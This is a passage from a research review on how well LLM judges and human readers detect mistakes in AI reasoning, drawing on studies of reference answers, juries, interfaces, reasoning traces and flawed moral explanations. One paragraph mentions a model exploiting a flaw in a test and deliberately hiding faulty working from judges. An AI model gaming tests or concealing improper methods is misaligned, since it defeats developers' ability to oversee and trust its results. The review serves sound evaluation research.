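The researchers also ran the test in reverse, giving judges a false reference for 50 solutions labeled as sound. The flag rate rose by 58 percentage points. Flagging these solutions was reasonable, because if the reference were correct, each would have to contain a false step. But 83% of the new flags blamed a specific step in the middle of the working, which would send readers looking for a mistake that, according to the labels, is not there.

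The test with matching false answers gives stronger evidence than the 24 critical cases, because it depends only on knowing that the answers are wrong, the label that people and models agreed on best, and because all seven judges moved in the same direction. Wrong reference answers are also common. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective, and they corrected the ones they kept. The same check is worth making wherever experts write the reference answers, as in some tests of financial questions.

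Similar effects appear on easier material. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. Without a solution to consult, the models' combined marks differed from the human marks by an average of 12.7% of the available marks. An official solution reduced the difference to 8.3%, while a deliberately false one raised it to 31.6%. The models still ranked the answers fairly well when given the false solution, with a rank correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.85 for unaided marking. They had been told to mark strictly against the supplied solution, so some of the added error came from following instructions. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values that AI agents pass to software tools. On two benchmarks, changing only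 the value named in the reference text lowered the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points.

Judges can also ignore a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to short factual questions with unrelated ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the judges, the worst failure was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer.

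A likely reason for the difference is that judges rely on their own knowledge when they are sure of a fact and defer to the reference when the answer is hard to work out. Newer models may also follow the reference more closely. GPT-5 lost only about two points on the same science questions, and in the physics study the two strongest judges were among those that deferred most. A grader should follow the reference when it defines the right answer, but doing so makes the grader more likely to err when the reference is wrong.

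Tests of whether a judge can check reasoning should withhold the reference answer in at least one condition and report results for right-answer solutions separately. For ordinary grading, a verified reference answer is still useful, especially if the judge commits to its own verdict before seeing it.

### Pooling several readings

A single judge without a reference found the exact step containing the mistake in only about a quarter of the flawed physics solutions. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, tested whether several judges find more between them. Each juror is a language model that reads a solution independently and lists the faults it finds, with the step, the severity and a supporting quotation. Then either one model checks and merges the lists, or a moderator runs a debate among the jurors. The moderator sees the debate but not the solution, which is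 meant to keep it from acting as another juror.

The main test used 200 solutions to advanced competition math problems, in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. The score combines the share of faulty steps caught with the share of sound steps passed, using the harmonic mean, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything or nothing:

| Judge | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, best of three separate readings | 69.3 |
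| Claude Opus 4.6, one reading | 73.7 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, merged lists | 80.3 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b jurors, debate | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4, one reading | 83.9 |

The jury with debate cost $12 for all 200 solutions, compared with $79 for Claude Opus 4.6. But outperforming Opus is weak evidence for the jury, because it pooled three readings by another model while Opus had only one. The jury did not beat one reading by GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, which also covers science and coding, the jury's lead over Opus was smaller (61.5 against 58.4).

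Combining the three jurors helped a great deal, even though they were copies of the same model. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, polling one judge repeatedly helped little, but those judges only had to choose between two answers. When jurors search a long solution for faults, each reading can find some that the others missed.

A majority vote loses that advantage because jurors rarely named the same step. Requiring a majority discarded many real faults, and scores were 9 to 26 points lower than with debate. Accepting every fault that any juror named kept most of the benefit and beat debate in two of six juries. The gain therefore came mainly from reading the solution several times, and debate served more to remove duplicates and contradictions.

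The scores measure only whether the jury flagged the right steps, not whether it described the faults correctly. Another experiment gives some indirect evidence that the descriptions were useful. Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, wrote 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, a US math competition, and a jury flagged 877 of them. The model then tried those problems again. It got 71.2% right when given only the numbers of the suspect steps, and 76.2% when also given the descriptions and severity ratings.

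The jury flagged 97% of the solutions with wrong answers, but also 33% of those with right answers. Nobody labeled the steps in these solutions, so the data can't show how many of the flags on solutions with right answers were false alarms.

### When a false step matters

A genuine mistake may still make no difference to the result. Yeadon and colleagues classified the mistakes in their 24 right-answer solutions by the part they played:

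| Role of the mistake | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an abandoned approach, or corrected later | 8 |
| In a side remark that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a calculation, but without effect on the answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

Two of the 237 solutions reached the right answer by luck. One was for a problem about how adding a mute to a violin's bridge changes certain parameters of a model of the instrument. Part of the problem was to determine whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The solution gave "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the added mass also lowers the frequency.

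*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in the much longer reasoning traces of models trained to think before answering. Language models split each trace into steps, linked every step to the earlier ones it relied on, and judged whether each inference was correct. The links let the researchers check whether the final answer depended on an error. On average, the final answer did not depend on 79.6% of the errors, while 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Most of the unused errors that the researchers inspected were in approaches the model had dropped or steps it had corrected.

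The 79.6% figure is more reliable than the breakdown of the remaining errors. When a different model annotated DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition math, the share of errors that went unused stayed at about 90%, but the share that led to wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The error labels are also imperfect. In a manual check of 153 steps marked as errors, 61% were clearly errors, 19% were "somewhat" wrong and 20% were not errors. The pattern also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-32B, which does not produce long traces of this kind, 63% of errors on competition math led to wrong answers.

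Someone who finds a mistake in a finished solution, and has no other way to check the answer, should still doubt the answer. In the physics set, 83 of the 107 solutions with a false step (78%) ended in a wrong answer. The physics study counts flawed solutions, while the other study counts individual errors in traces that can run to hundreds of steps. A long trace contains many false starts, whereas the steps in a finished solution are supposed to support its answer.

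Even when the final answer is right, a mistake in the working matters to a reader who uses more than that answer. One physics problem asked for the amplitude of a wave after it had passed through a slab of material. The solution gave the right amplitude but described the wave's phase wrongly, which is a problem only for a reader who goes on to use the phase.

Noticing faulty working behind a right answer also matters to a developer who wants to catch a model reaching acceptable results by improper means, such as exploiting a flaw in a test. Yeadon and colleagues studied right answers with mistakes in the working partly because they resemble this situation. But the mistakes they studied were ordinary and mostly harmless, and no model was trying to hide them, so the results can't show how often a judge would catch deliberate deception.

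The risk is clearest when someone will use the method again. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by saying that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. A teacher who checks only the answer will not correct the misunderstanding.

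Among 20,964 real responses from a math teaching platform, 343 had a right answer with faulty reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the five models tested, detected 84% of a sample of 61 such responses. Because these cases are rare, Imran and Bulathwela estimate that the model would raise about four false alarms for every real case it caught. The published rates suggest the ratio would be closer to three to one if the model screened only pupils with right answers.

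Two types of question accounted for 71% of the 343 cases, because a common wrong rule happened to give the right answer for the numbers chosen. Question writers can prevent many of these cases by trying the common wrong rules first and changing the numbers if one gives the right answer.

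## Readers look for planted mistakes in step-by-step solutions

LLM judges often noticed that a physics solution was wrong without finding its first mistake. Two controlled studies gave people a similar but easier task. The researchers planted one mistake in a short solution, and readers had to decide whether the solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step. Both studies compared ways of presenting the reasoning. Added structure helped readers in one study, but readers in the other did best with plain steps.

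A problem used as an example in one of the studies asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. A correct solution could have four steps:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. In feet, the sides are 60 ÷ 12 = 5 and 120 ÷ 12 = 10.
4. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

A planted mistake might be dividing by 10 instead of 12 in step 3, which makes the sides 6 and 12 feet and the area 72 square feet. A reader who answers "incorrect" has detected the mistake, and one who also names step 3 has located it.

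### The same steps in four interfaces

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates on school math word problems from the GSM8K collection. The wrong solutions came from an existing dataset with nine types of planted mistake, including miscalculations, missing steps and faulty unit conversions. Each solution had four to seven steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tagged the facts, steps and variables in each solution, and the researchers used the same tags to generate all four interfaces. Each student used only one interface.

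The plain-text interface showed the problem, the steps and the final answer. The three interactive interfaces also summarized the problem's key numbers, gave each variable its own color and let students play the solution forward and back. One interactive interface kept the solution as text but showed one step at a time. The pseudocode interface turned each step into a line such as "width = 10 × 6." The graph interface drew the solution as linked boxes, so that "10 tiles" and "6 inches" would both lead to "60 inches."

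| Interface | Named the faulty step | Judged the solution correctly | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66.1% | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 79.3% | 80.6% | 59.5 |
| Pseudocode | 80.1% | 82.5% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.2% | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The accuracy figures in the third column look good until one knows that each student saw nine wrong solutions and only one right one. A student who answered "incorrect" every time, without reading anything, would have scored 90%, better than the average in any of the four groups. If *s* is the share of wrong solutions that students catch and *t* the share of right ones that they accept, then

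accuracy = 0.9·*s* + 0.1·*t*

Since *t* must be between 0 and 1, the graph group caught between 84% and 95% of the wrong solutions and the plain-text group between 71% and 82%, so the graph group did catch more. But those students may only have been more willing to answer "incorrect." Each student saw one right solution, which gives about 30 per interface, too few to measure false alarms reliably. Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of more appropriate reliance on the model. That interpretation would also require evidence that students accept correct solutions.

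They explain that a balanced test with all nine types of mistake would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they thought too tiring. They could instead have given each student five right and five wrong solutions and rotated the types of mistake among students.

Localization is the more informative measure because a student who calls every solution wrong still has to find the mistake. Guessing among four to seven steps would succeed only 14% to 25% of the time. The paper is unclear about whether the localization figures cover all the wrong solutions or only those that a student called wrong. If they cover only those called wrong, the graph's real advantage is larger than 19 points, because the plain-text group called fewer of the wrong solutions wrong.

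The statistics contain at least one reporting error. The paper prints the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and response time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce identical values, and the result is especially doubtful for time, where no two interfaces differed significantly. One follow-up statistic for localization, a Mann–Whitney *U* of 300.8, is impossible as printed because *U* is always a multiple of 0.5. The graph's advantage over plain text is probably still real, because a gap of 19 points is large for groups of about 30 students who each checked nine wrong solutions.

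The evidence that the graph itself was responsible is weaker. The interactive text interface kept the sentences and still accounted for 13 of the 19 points, and the three interactive interfaces did not differ significantly in accuracy. Much of the benefit may come from features they share, such as the summary of the problem's numbers. A student checking the tile problem can compare "6 inches" in the solution with "6 inches" in the summary without rereading the question. The study did not test these features separately.

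The study also can't show which types of mistake the interfaces help with. Accuracy did not differ significantly between interfaces for any single type, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benefit generalizes across types. But each student saw each type only once, which is too little data to tell whether the interfaces help with mistakes in general or only with a few types.

The students could also have solved these problems themselves, since GSM8K is written for children in grades 3 to 8. A student who works out that the bathroom measures 50 square feet knows that a solution ending in 72 is wrong before looking for the mistake.

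### Six ways of writing the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used six prompting methods to vary how GPT-5 wrote its reasoning, and showed the results to 50 people recruited in university classes. Researchers had developed these methods mainly to make models more accurate.

The prompt "Let's think step by step" produces plain chain-of-thought, which would look like the four steps of the tile solution. Plan-and-Solve would first state a plan (find both sides in inches, convert them to feet, multiply) and then carry it out. Least-to-Most would split the problem into smaller questions, such as "How long is each side in feet?", and answer them in order. Buffer of Thoughts would retrieve a general template for this type of problem and fill in the numbers. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought, here five, and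 takes the most common answer. As a baseline, the researchers asked GPT-5 for an answer without prompting it to reason.

The final set had 27 problems covering school math, logic, and factual questions that require combining several facts. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. The solutions had about four steps on average, and the researchers planted one mistake in some of them. Each participant looked for mistakes in solutions to one problem, shown in all six formats in random order, some with a mistake and some without.

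| Format | Named the faulty step | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain-of-thought | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Least-to-Most | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Answer without prompted reasoning | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
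| Buffer of Thoughts | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

The localization figures count only cases in which a participant picked out a step as faulty. In every format, participants noticed that something was wrong in between 92% and 96% of the flawed solutions. Seeing the same problem six times probably helped, because they could compare a flawed version with the correct ones.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that are worse for checking, but their numbers are too small to support much of this. Plan-and-Solve received the most votes for overall helpfulness, yet it had one of the lowest localization rates and one of the highest false-alarm rates. It beat plain chain-of-thought by only 13 votes to 11. The difference in false alarms is five cases against two, and by an exact test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The study also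 counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, although a reader who gives that answer has not reported a mistake.

The gap in locating mistakes is harder to dismiss. Participants located the mistake in 21 of 22 responses with plain chain-of-thought, but in only 12 of 21 with Plan-and-Solve. If all the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.4% of the time. But the responses for each format came from only six flawed solutions, so one or two confusing mistakes could explain much of the gap. Participants who located a mistake also chose its type from a list, and 10 of 21 chose correctly with plain chain-of-thought, while none of the 12 did with Plan-and-Solve. This is some evidence that the mistakes planted in the Plan-and-Solve solutions may have been unusually hard to classify, regardless of the format.

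A plan can also make it unclear where a mistake is. Suppose the plan for the tile problem says to convert inches to feet by dividing by 10, and a later step does so. One reader might mark the plan as the mistake and another might mark the division, but the scoring would accept only one of these answers. The study does not report whether this happened.

On more specific questions, participants' opinions matched their performance better than the overall votes suggest. Participants most often chose plain chain-of-thought as the format that made incorrect steps easiest to detect (16 of 50), and it did have the best results. They most often chose Least-to-Most as the format that made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong (13 of 50), and its localization rate was nearly as high. Plan-and-Solve got the most votes for making people confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning (16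 of 50). Developers should worry if confidence rises without better checking, but this study is too small to establish that it did.

### Changing the interface or changing the text

The two studies are compatible because they tested different changes. Zhou and colleagues changed the interface but kept the steps. A graph of the tile solution contains the same four calculations as the text, with lines showing which numbers each calculation uses. Lim and colleagues changed the text itself, and a plan or a template gives the reader more statements to check, any of which could be wrong or merely look suspicious.

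Plain chain-of-thought was the weakest condition in one study and the strongest in the other because the studies compared it with different alternatives. The 66.1% and 95.5% are also not comparable. Students in the first study typed the number of the faulty step after seeing a problem once, whereas participants in the second chose from a list of steps and could compare six versions.

The results are compatible with recommending that the model write plain steps and the interface show how they connect. Neither study fully tested this recommendation. The first study's graphs did present ordinary step-by-step solutions, but nobody has compared them with graphs of Plan-and-Solve or Least-to-Most solutions for the same readers.

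Labels and headings do not necessarily show readers which steps matter. Lim and colleagues asked participants to name the step that led most directly to the answer. Chance-corrected agreement between participants was 0.19 for Least-to-Most and 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts, compared with 0.30 for plain chain-of-thought.

### Plans people prefer and plans that help them

A larger study gives better evidence about preference and performance, though on a different task. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve math and trivia questions by following step-by-step plans that language models had written. Each of the 300 questions had two plans. Most participants first chose the plan they expected to help them more, and the software then assigned one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. Participants had a calculator for math, web search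 for trivia and three minutes per question.

Because different people used each plan, a good plan could look bad if weak solvers happened to get it. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form,

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is a person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with a given plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The question is the same for both plans, so the plan with the lower β is the more helpful one. The full model also takes into account how quickly people reached correct answers.

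The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the math questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, picked the more helpful plan for 58.7% and 56.3%. Six reward models, which developers train largely on human preferences to score responses, had accuracies from 51% to 60%. With 150 questions of each kind, each figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points, so the results do not show that GPT-4o was a better judge than people. GPT-4o was better at predicting which plan people would prefer than at identifying the more helpful one, with an accuracy of 67% for math and 69% for trivia.

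A basketball question shows that people can prefer the less helpful of two correct plans. A player scores 345 points in 15 games, including four free throws and five two-point baskets per game, and the question asks how many three-pointers she averages per game. One plan works with totals. It subtracts 60 and 150 from 345, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and so 3 per game. The other plan keeps the numbers smaller by first dividing 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game. It then subtracts 4 and 10 and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Most people preferred the plan with totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right at the first attempt, while everyone who used the other plan did.

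The low prediction rates alone do not prove that people choose badly. On average, fewer than ten people used each plan, so the label "more helpful" is unreliable, and nobody can predict which of two about equally good plans will come out ahead. Balepur and colleagues show that the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results than the worse one, but they sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce a gap even between identical plans.

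The random assignment allows a stronger test that does not depend on these labels. If people knew which plan would help them, they should have done better when the software happened to give them the one they had chosen. They were generally about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had rejected. Their choices therefore predicted little about which plan would help, either because people misjudged the plans or because the plans rarely differed enough to matter.

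People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. A handful of visible features like these explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37% to 58% in the models' preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in how much a plan helped. This is a reason to distrust ratings of explanations more generally, though following a plan is a different task from finding a mistake in one.

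### A trace compared with no trace

Zhou et al. and Lim et al. compared ways of showing reasoning, so a developer can't use their results to decide whether to show it at all. Even in Lim et al.'s baseline without prompted reasoning, participants had to look for a faulty step in whatever GPT-5 had written.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) included a group that saw only answers. They recruited high school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but easy enough that they could follow a solution. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

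| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more of the correct answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones, so their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was 47.3% when people saw only the answer and 41.9% when they saw the trace. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since people who read it accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones.

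The evidence that traces help is also weak. With about 200 judgments per group, the 95% interval for the improvement in accuracy runs from roughly −3 to +16 percentage points, and it would be wider if it allowed for differences between people. The change in how often people accepted wrong answers is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. It could therefore be as large as the effect Cai and colleagues found in LLM judges, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 13 points when they read a plausible justification.

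Participants' opinions of the traces were again a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A trace that makes sense to readers may convince them without helping them judge the answer.

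Showing arguments on both sides led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers and the same overall accuracy as showing the trace. Its advantage over showing only the answer could be due to chance, but testing it on a larger group would be inexpensive. Many users can't see full traces anyway. In a March 2026 survey of seven providers, reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only summaries, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw reasoning.

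### Long traces that nobody has edited

Both studies of planted mistakes used short solutions, each with one mistake that the researchers chose. A graph that makes four calculations easy to follow could become unreadable when it shows the hundred or more steps of a reasoning model's trace.

Few studies have tested how well people read natural traces. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people with university degrees parts of traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. For each marked sentence, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers determined the right choice by deleting each earlier sentence in turn and checking whether the model then wrote something different. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

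This result is about faithfulness. It shows that readers can't reconstruct how a model produced its text by following the apparent logic, even on school math problems. It does not show that people are bad at finding mistakes. In one example, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence had stated that distance, but the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Someone checking the argument should look at the sentence about the distance, because it makes the later one true, but the experiment would have marked that choice wrong.

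*When the Chain Breaks*, by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, describes ReasonDiag, a tool meant to help people find mistakes in long reasoning traces. Before building it, the researchers asked nine experienced users to diagnose an example trace. Several found it too long and repetitive. Some could not connect conclusions to their premises, particularly where the reasoning branched or included self-corrections.

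ReasonDiag first splits a trace into sentences. A language model then picks out the ones that make checkable claims and links each one to the earlier sentences it depends on. The tool looks up factual claims on the web. For logical steps, a language model translates the premises and conclusion into formulas, and a program called Z3 checks whether the conclusion follows. The interface marks suspected mistakes in red and draws arcs to later steps that rely on them.

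The researchers tested the detector on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labeled. They compared it with a simple prompt that asked GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error:

| Average over 13 traces | ReasonDiag | Simple GPT-5 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found (recall) | 80.1% | 65.8% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| F1, which combines the two | 0.386 | 0.470 |

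The tool was deliberately designed to favor recall. It flags a factual claim when it finds conflicting sources or none, and it flags a logical step for any small gap or unstated assumption. The researchers argue that a missed mistake is worse for a reader than a false alarm, because the reader would have to search the whole trace to find it. That is reasonable when the flags are few and mostly right, but in four of the 13 traces, more than 90% of the flags were false. About 44% of the false alarms arose because the tool wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged later steps that relied on it. A reader who recognizes the early step as the source can dismiss the whole group by checking that step.

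In one session, the tool worked as intended. A mathematics student received a 97-step trace of an arithmetic problem. The interface showed that the final answer depended on a suspected mistake, and she followed the red lines back to it. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there.

She was one of 16 people who used ReasonDiag on two traces and then rated it. They gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. But Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 found the right step, and no comparison group read the traces as plain text. Their claim that the tool works better than plain text alone is therefore based on users' opinions, which predicted little in the study of plans. A better test would give one group ReasonDiag and another the same traces as plain text with GPT-5's simpler flags, and count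 how many in each group find the first mistake.

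## Eight hundred readers judge flawed moral reasoning

A missing step in a math solution, unlike a miscalculation, leaves no false statement for a careful reader to point to. The studies of planted math mistakes had too little data to compare how well people notice different kinds of flaw. An experiment with 800 people made that comparison using explanations of a model's moral judgments about pictures.

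Each person saw an image, a short description of a situation, a step-by-step explanation and a verdict, such as "Morally wrong." They answered yes or no when asked if they detected an error in the reasoning, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the response overall. The scenarios came from *MORALISE*, a benchmark that tests the moral judgments of models that process both images and text. It contains 2,566 pairs of real images and texts, according to *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), which also used it.

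### How the researchers planted the flaws

GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the original explanations. The researchers instructed it to describe only what the image showed or the text stated, and to skip no critical step. They then checked all 800 by hand and regenerated any that were incomplete, contradictory or partly invented.

To illustrate the flaws, suppose that an image shows a car in a parking space with a wheelchair symbol. A clean explanation might read:

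1. The car is in a space reserved for disabled people.
2. According to the text, the driver has no disability and parks there every day.
3. Taking a reserved space deprives someone who needs it.
4. The behavior is morally wrong.

A language model identified the sentences that the verdict depended on most, and the researchers' procedure changed one of them. To create an omission, it deleted the sentence (step 3, for example) and smoothed the transition. To create a contradiction, it reversed the sentence's main claim, so step 3 might become "The space is open to every driver, so taking it deprives nobody." To create an invention, it added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported, such as a man in a wheelchair waiting beside the car.

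A model then checked that each altered explanation contained the intended flaw and no other, and those that failed were redone. Two people also reviewed a sample of 120. Each explanation came in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Explanations in different tones differed in words such as "might" and "definitely" but were nearly the same length.

### Readers seldom reported omissions

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | After subtracting false alarms | Balanced accuracy |
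|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 points | 0.62 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points | 0.77 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 points | 0.75 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error when there was none, some of the 39.4% would probably have done so whatever they read. Subtracting the false alarms leaves 24 points for omissions, less than half the figure for either of the other flaws. Even 24 points may be too high, because readers did not have to name the error, so someone who disliked the wording of step 2 would count as having detected the missing step 3.

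The verdict also affected the answers. The benchmark labels each scenario, and half of the experimental conditions used verdicts that contradicted the label:

| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matches label | Reported an error, verdict contradicts label | Trust, verdict matches | Trust, verdict contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
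| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

False alarms on clean reasoning rose from 4% to 27% when the verdict contradicted the label. The researchers suggest that some people treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error. That inference is reasonable, because an argument with a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a bad step. Some of these "false alarms" may therefore have been fair criticism. Omissions were the hardest flaw to detect, whether or not the verdict matched the label.

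### Trust followed agreement with the verdict

Trust and agreement were closely correlated (*r* = 0.82), and both generally fell as more readers detected errors. As the table shows, people trusted contradictory reasoning with a verdict that matched the label (3.10) more than clean reasoning with a verdict that didn't (1.97). Even when the verdict matched, a contradiction in the reasoning lowered average trust from 4.45 to 3.10.

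The correlation is weaker evidence of careless reading than it seems, because the trust question covered the whole response, including the verdict. Few people would say they trusted a response whose conclusion they rejected. A separate question about trust in the reasoning would have been a better test.

The researchers also counted people who reported no error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5 out of 7. For omissions, this group made up 42% of readers when the verdict matched the label and 35% when it didn't, compared with 9% to 14% for the other flaws. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the 95% interval for the 42% should run from about 33% to 52%, which is wider than the published 36% to 48%. Omissions still differ clearly from the other flaws.

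Overlooking an omission is not always a failure. Almost anyone reading about the parking space would supply step 3 without noticing it was missing, and the researchers acknowledge that some omissions may have seemed too obvious to mention. But readers can't supply what they don't know, such as a second obstacle to a housing application or a warning missing from medical advice. People seldom reported omissions in the experiment, but it didn't measure how often omissions misled them.

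### A confident tone

Readers reported fewer errors when the explanation sounded confident, while their agreement and trust stayed about the same. Hedging had little effect on detection. A confident tone reduced detection most for omissions, by about 10 percentage points compared with a neutral tone. If the 800 people were divided evenly, only about 33 saw each combination of verdict, flaw and tone. A 10-point difference between two groups of that size is uncertain by about 23 points in either direction, so the evidence is stronger for a general effect of tone than for a larger effect on omissions.

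The researchers conclude that confident wording inflates reliance. The flat trust ratings don't fit that conclusion, but the experiment was probably too small to detect an effect on trust. If noticing an error lowers a reader's trust by two points, and 10% fewer readers notice one, average trust rises by only 0.2 points out of 7.

Models tend to sound confident. In a survey of six older models, words that express certainty appeared in 23% to 36% of outputs, and hedges in only 4% to 9%.

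### An LLM judge with the same task

The researchers also gave the explanations to an LLM judge. In one prompt, they asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, to match the question they had asked people. In another, they defined the three flaws, and in a third, they also told the judge to check for a missing premise that the verdict needed.

| Share reported as containing an error | Clean | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail |
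|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| LLM judge, general question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| LLM judge, flaws defined | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| LLM judge, told to check for omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the general question, the model judge flagged reasoning with omissions only 11 percentage points more often than clean reasoning. It was better than people at detecting inventions but apparently worse at detecting omissions. An organization that adds a judge like this to its human reviewers, and asks both a general question, will therefore still miss many omissions.

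Defining the flaws raised the judge's detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. Telling the judge to look for omissions in particular made it flag half of the clean explanations, and its balanced accuracy for omissions fell from about 0.80 to 0.70.

The high scores with definitions come partly from how the researchers made the explanations. They kept a flawed version only if a model had found the intended flaw in it, so the test contained few flaws that models can't detect. Zhao and colleagues also gave their judges detailed instructions to look for missing grounds, but those judges did little better than chance on natural justifications. The eight hundred readers did not get the definitions, which might have helped them just as much.

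### Are omissions the most common flaw?

The researchers argue that omission, the flaw readers notice least, is also the one models produce most, which would make ordinary explanations riskier than the detection rates alone suggest. In an early survey, GPT-4 labeled 1,200 explanations from six models. It put omissions at 36% to 42% for proprietary models such as GPT-4o, while open models produced more contradictions and inventions. People also labeled 300 explanations from four models, and omissions were again the most frequent flaw.

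Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, gives a natural example. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the concern that a teaching system could hinder genuine learning, but its final answer didn't take that concern into account. GPT-5-mini's output included the trade-off, and its answer was built around it.

The evidence for newer models is much weaker. The researchers had GPT-5.2 explain its judgments of 50 scenarios under each of three prompts, and their judge found errors in 23%, 26% and 19% of the explanations. But this judge used the prompt with definitions, which flagged 20% of clean explanations. Collot and colleagues' formula for reported flaw rates can be rearranged to estimate the true rate *x* from the reported rate *y*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Using the judge's sensitivity to omissions,

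*x* = (*y* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.79 − 0.20) ≈ 0.05

so only about 5% of the explanations may have been flawed. For the other two prompts, the estimates are about 10% and zero. The reported rates also contain a puzzle, because 23% and 19% of 50 explanations are not whole numbers. Omissions may well be the most common flaw in GPT-5.2's explanations too, but these figures can't show it.

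### Who the readers were

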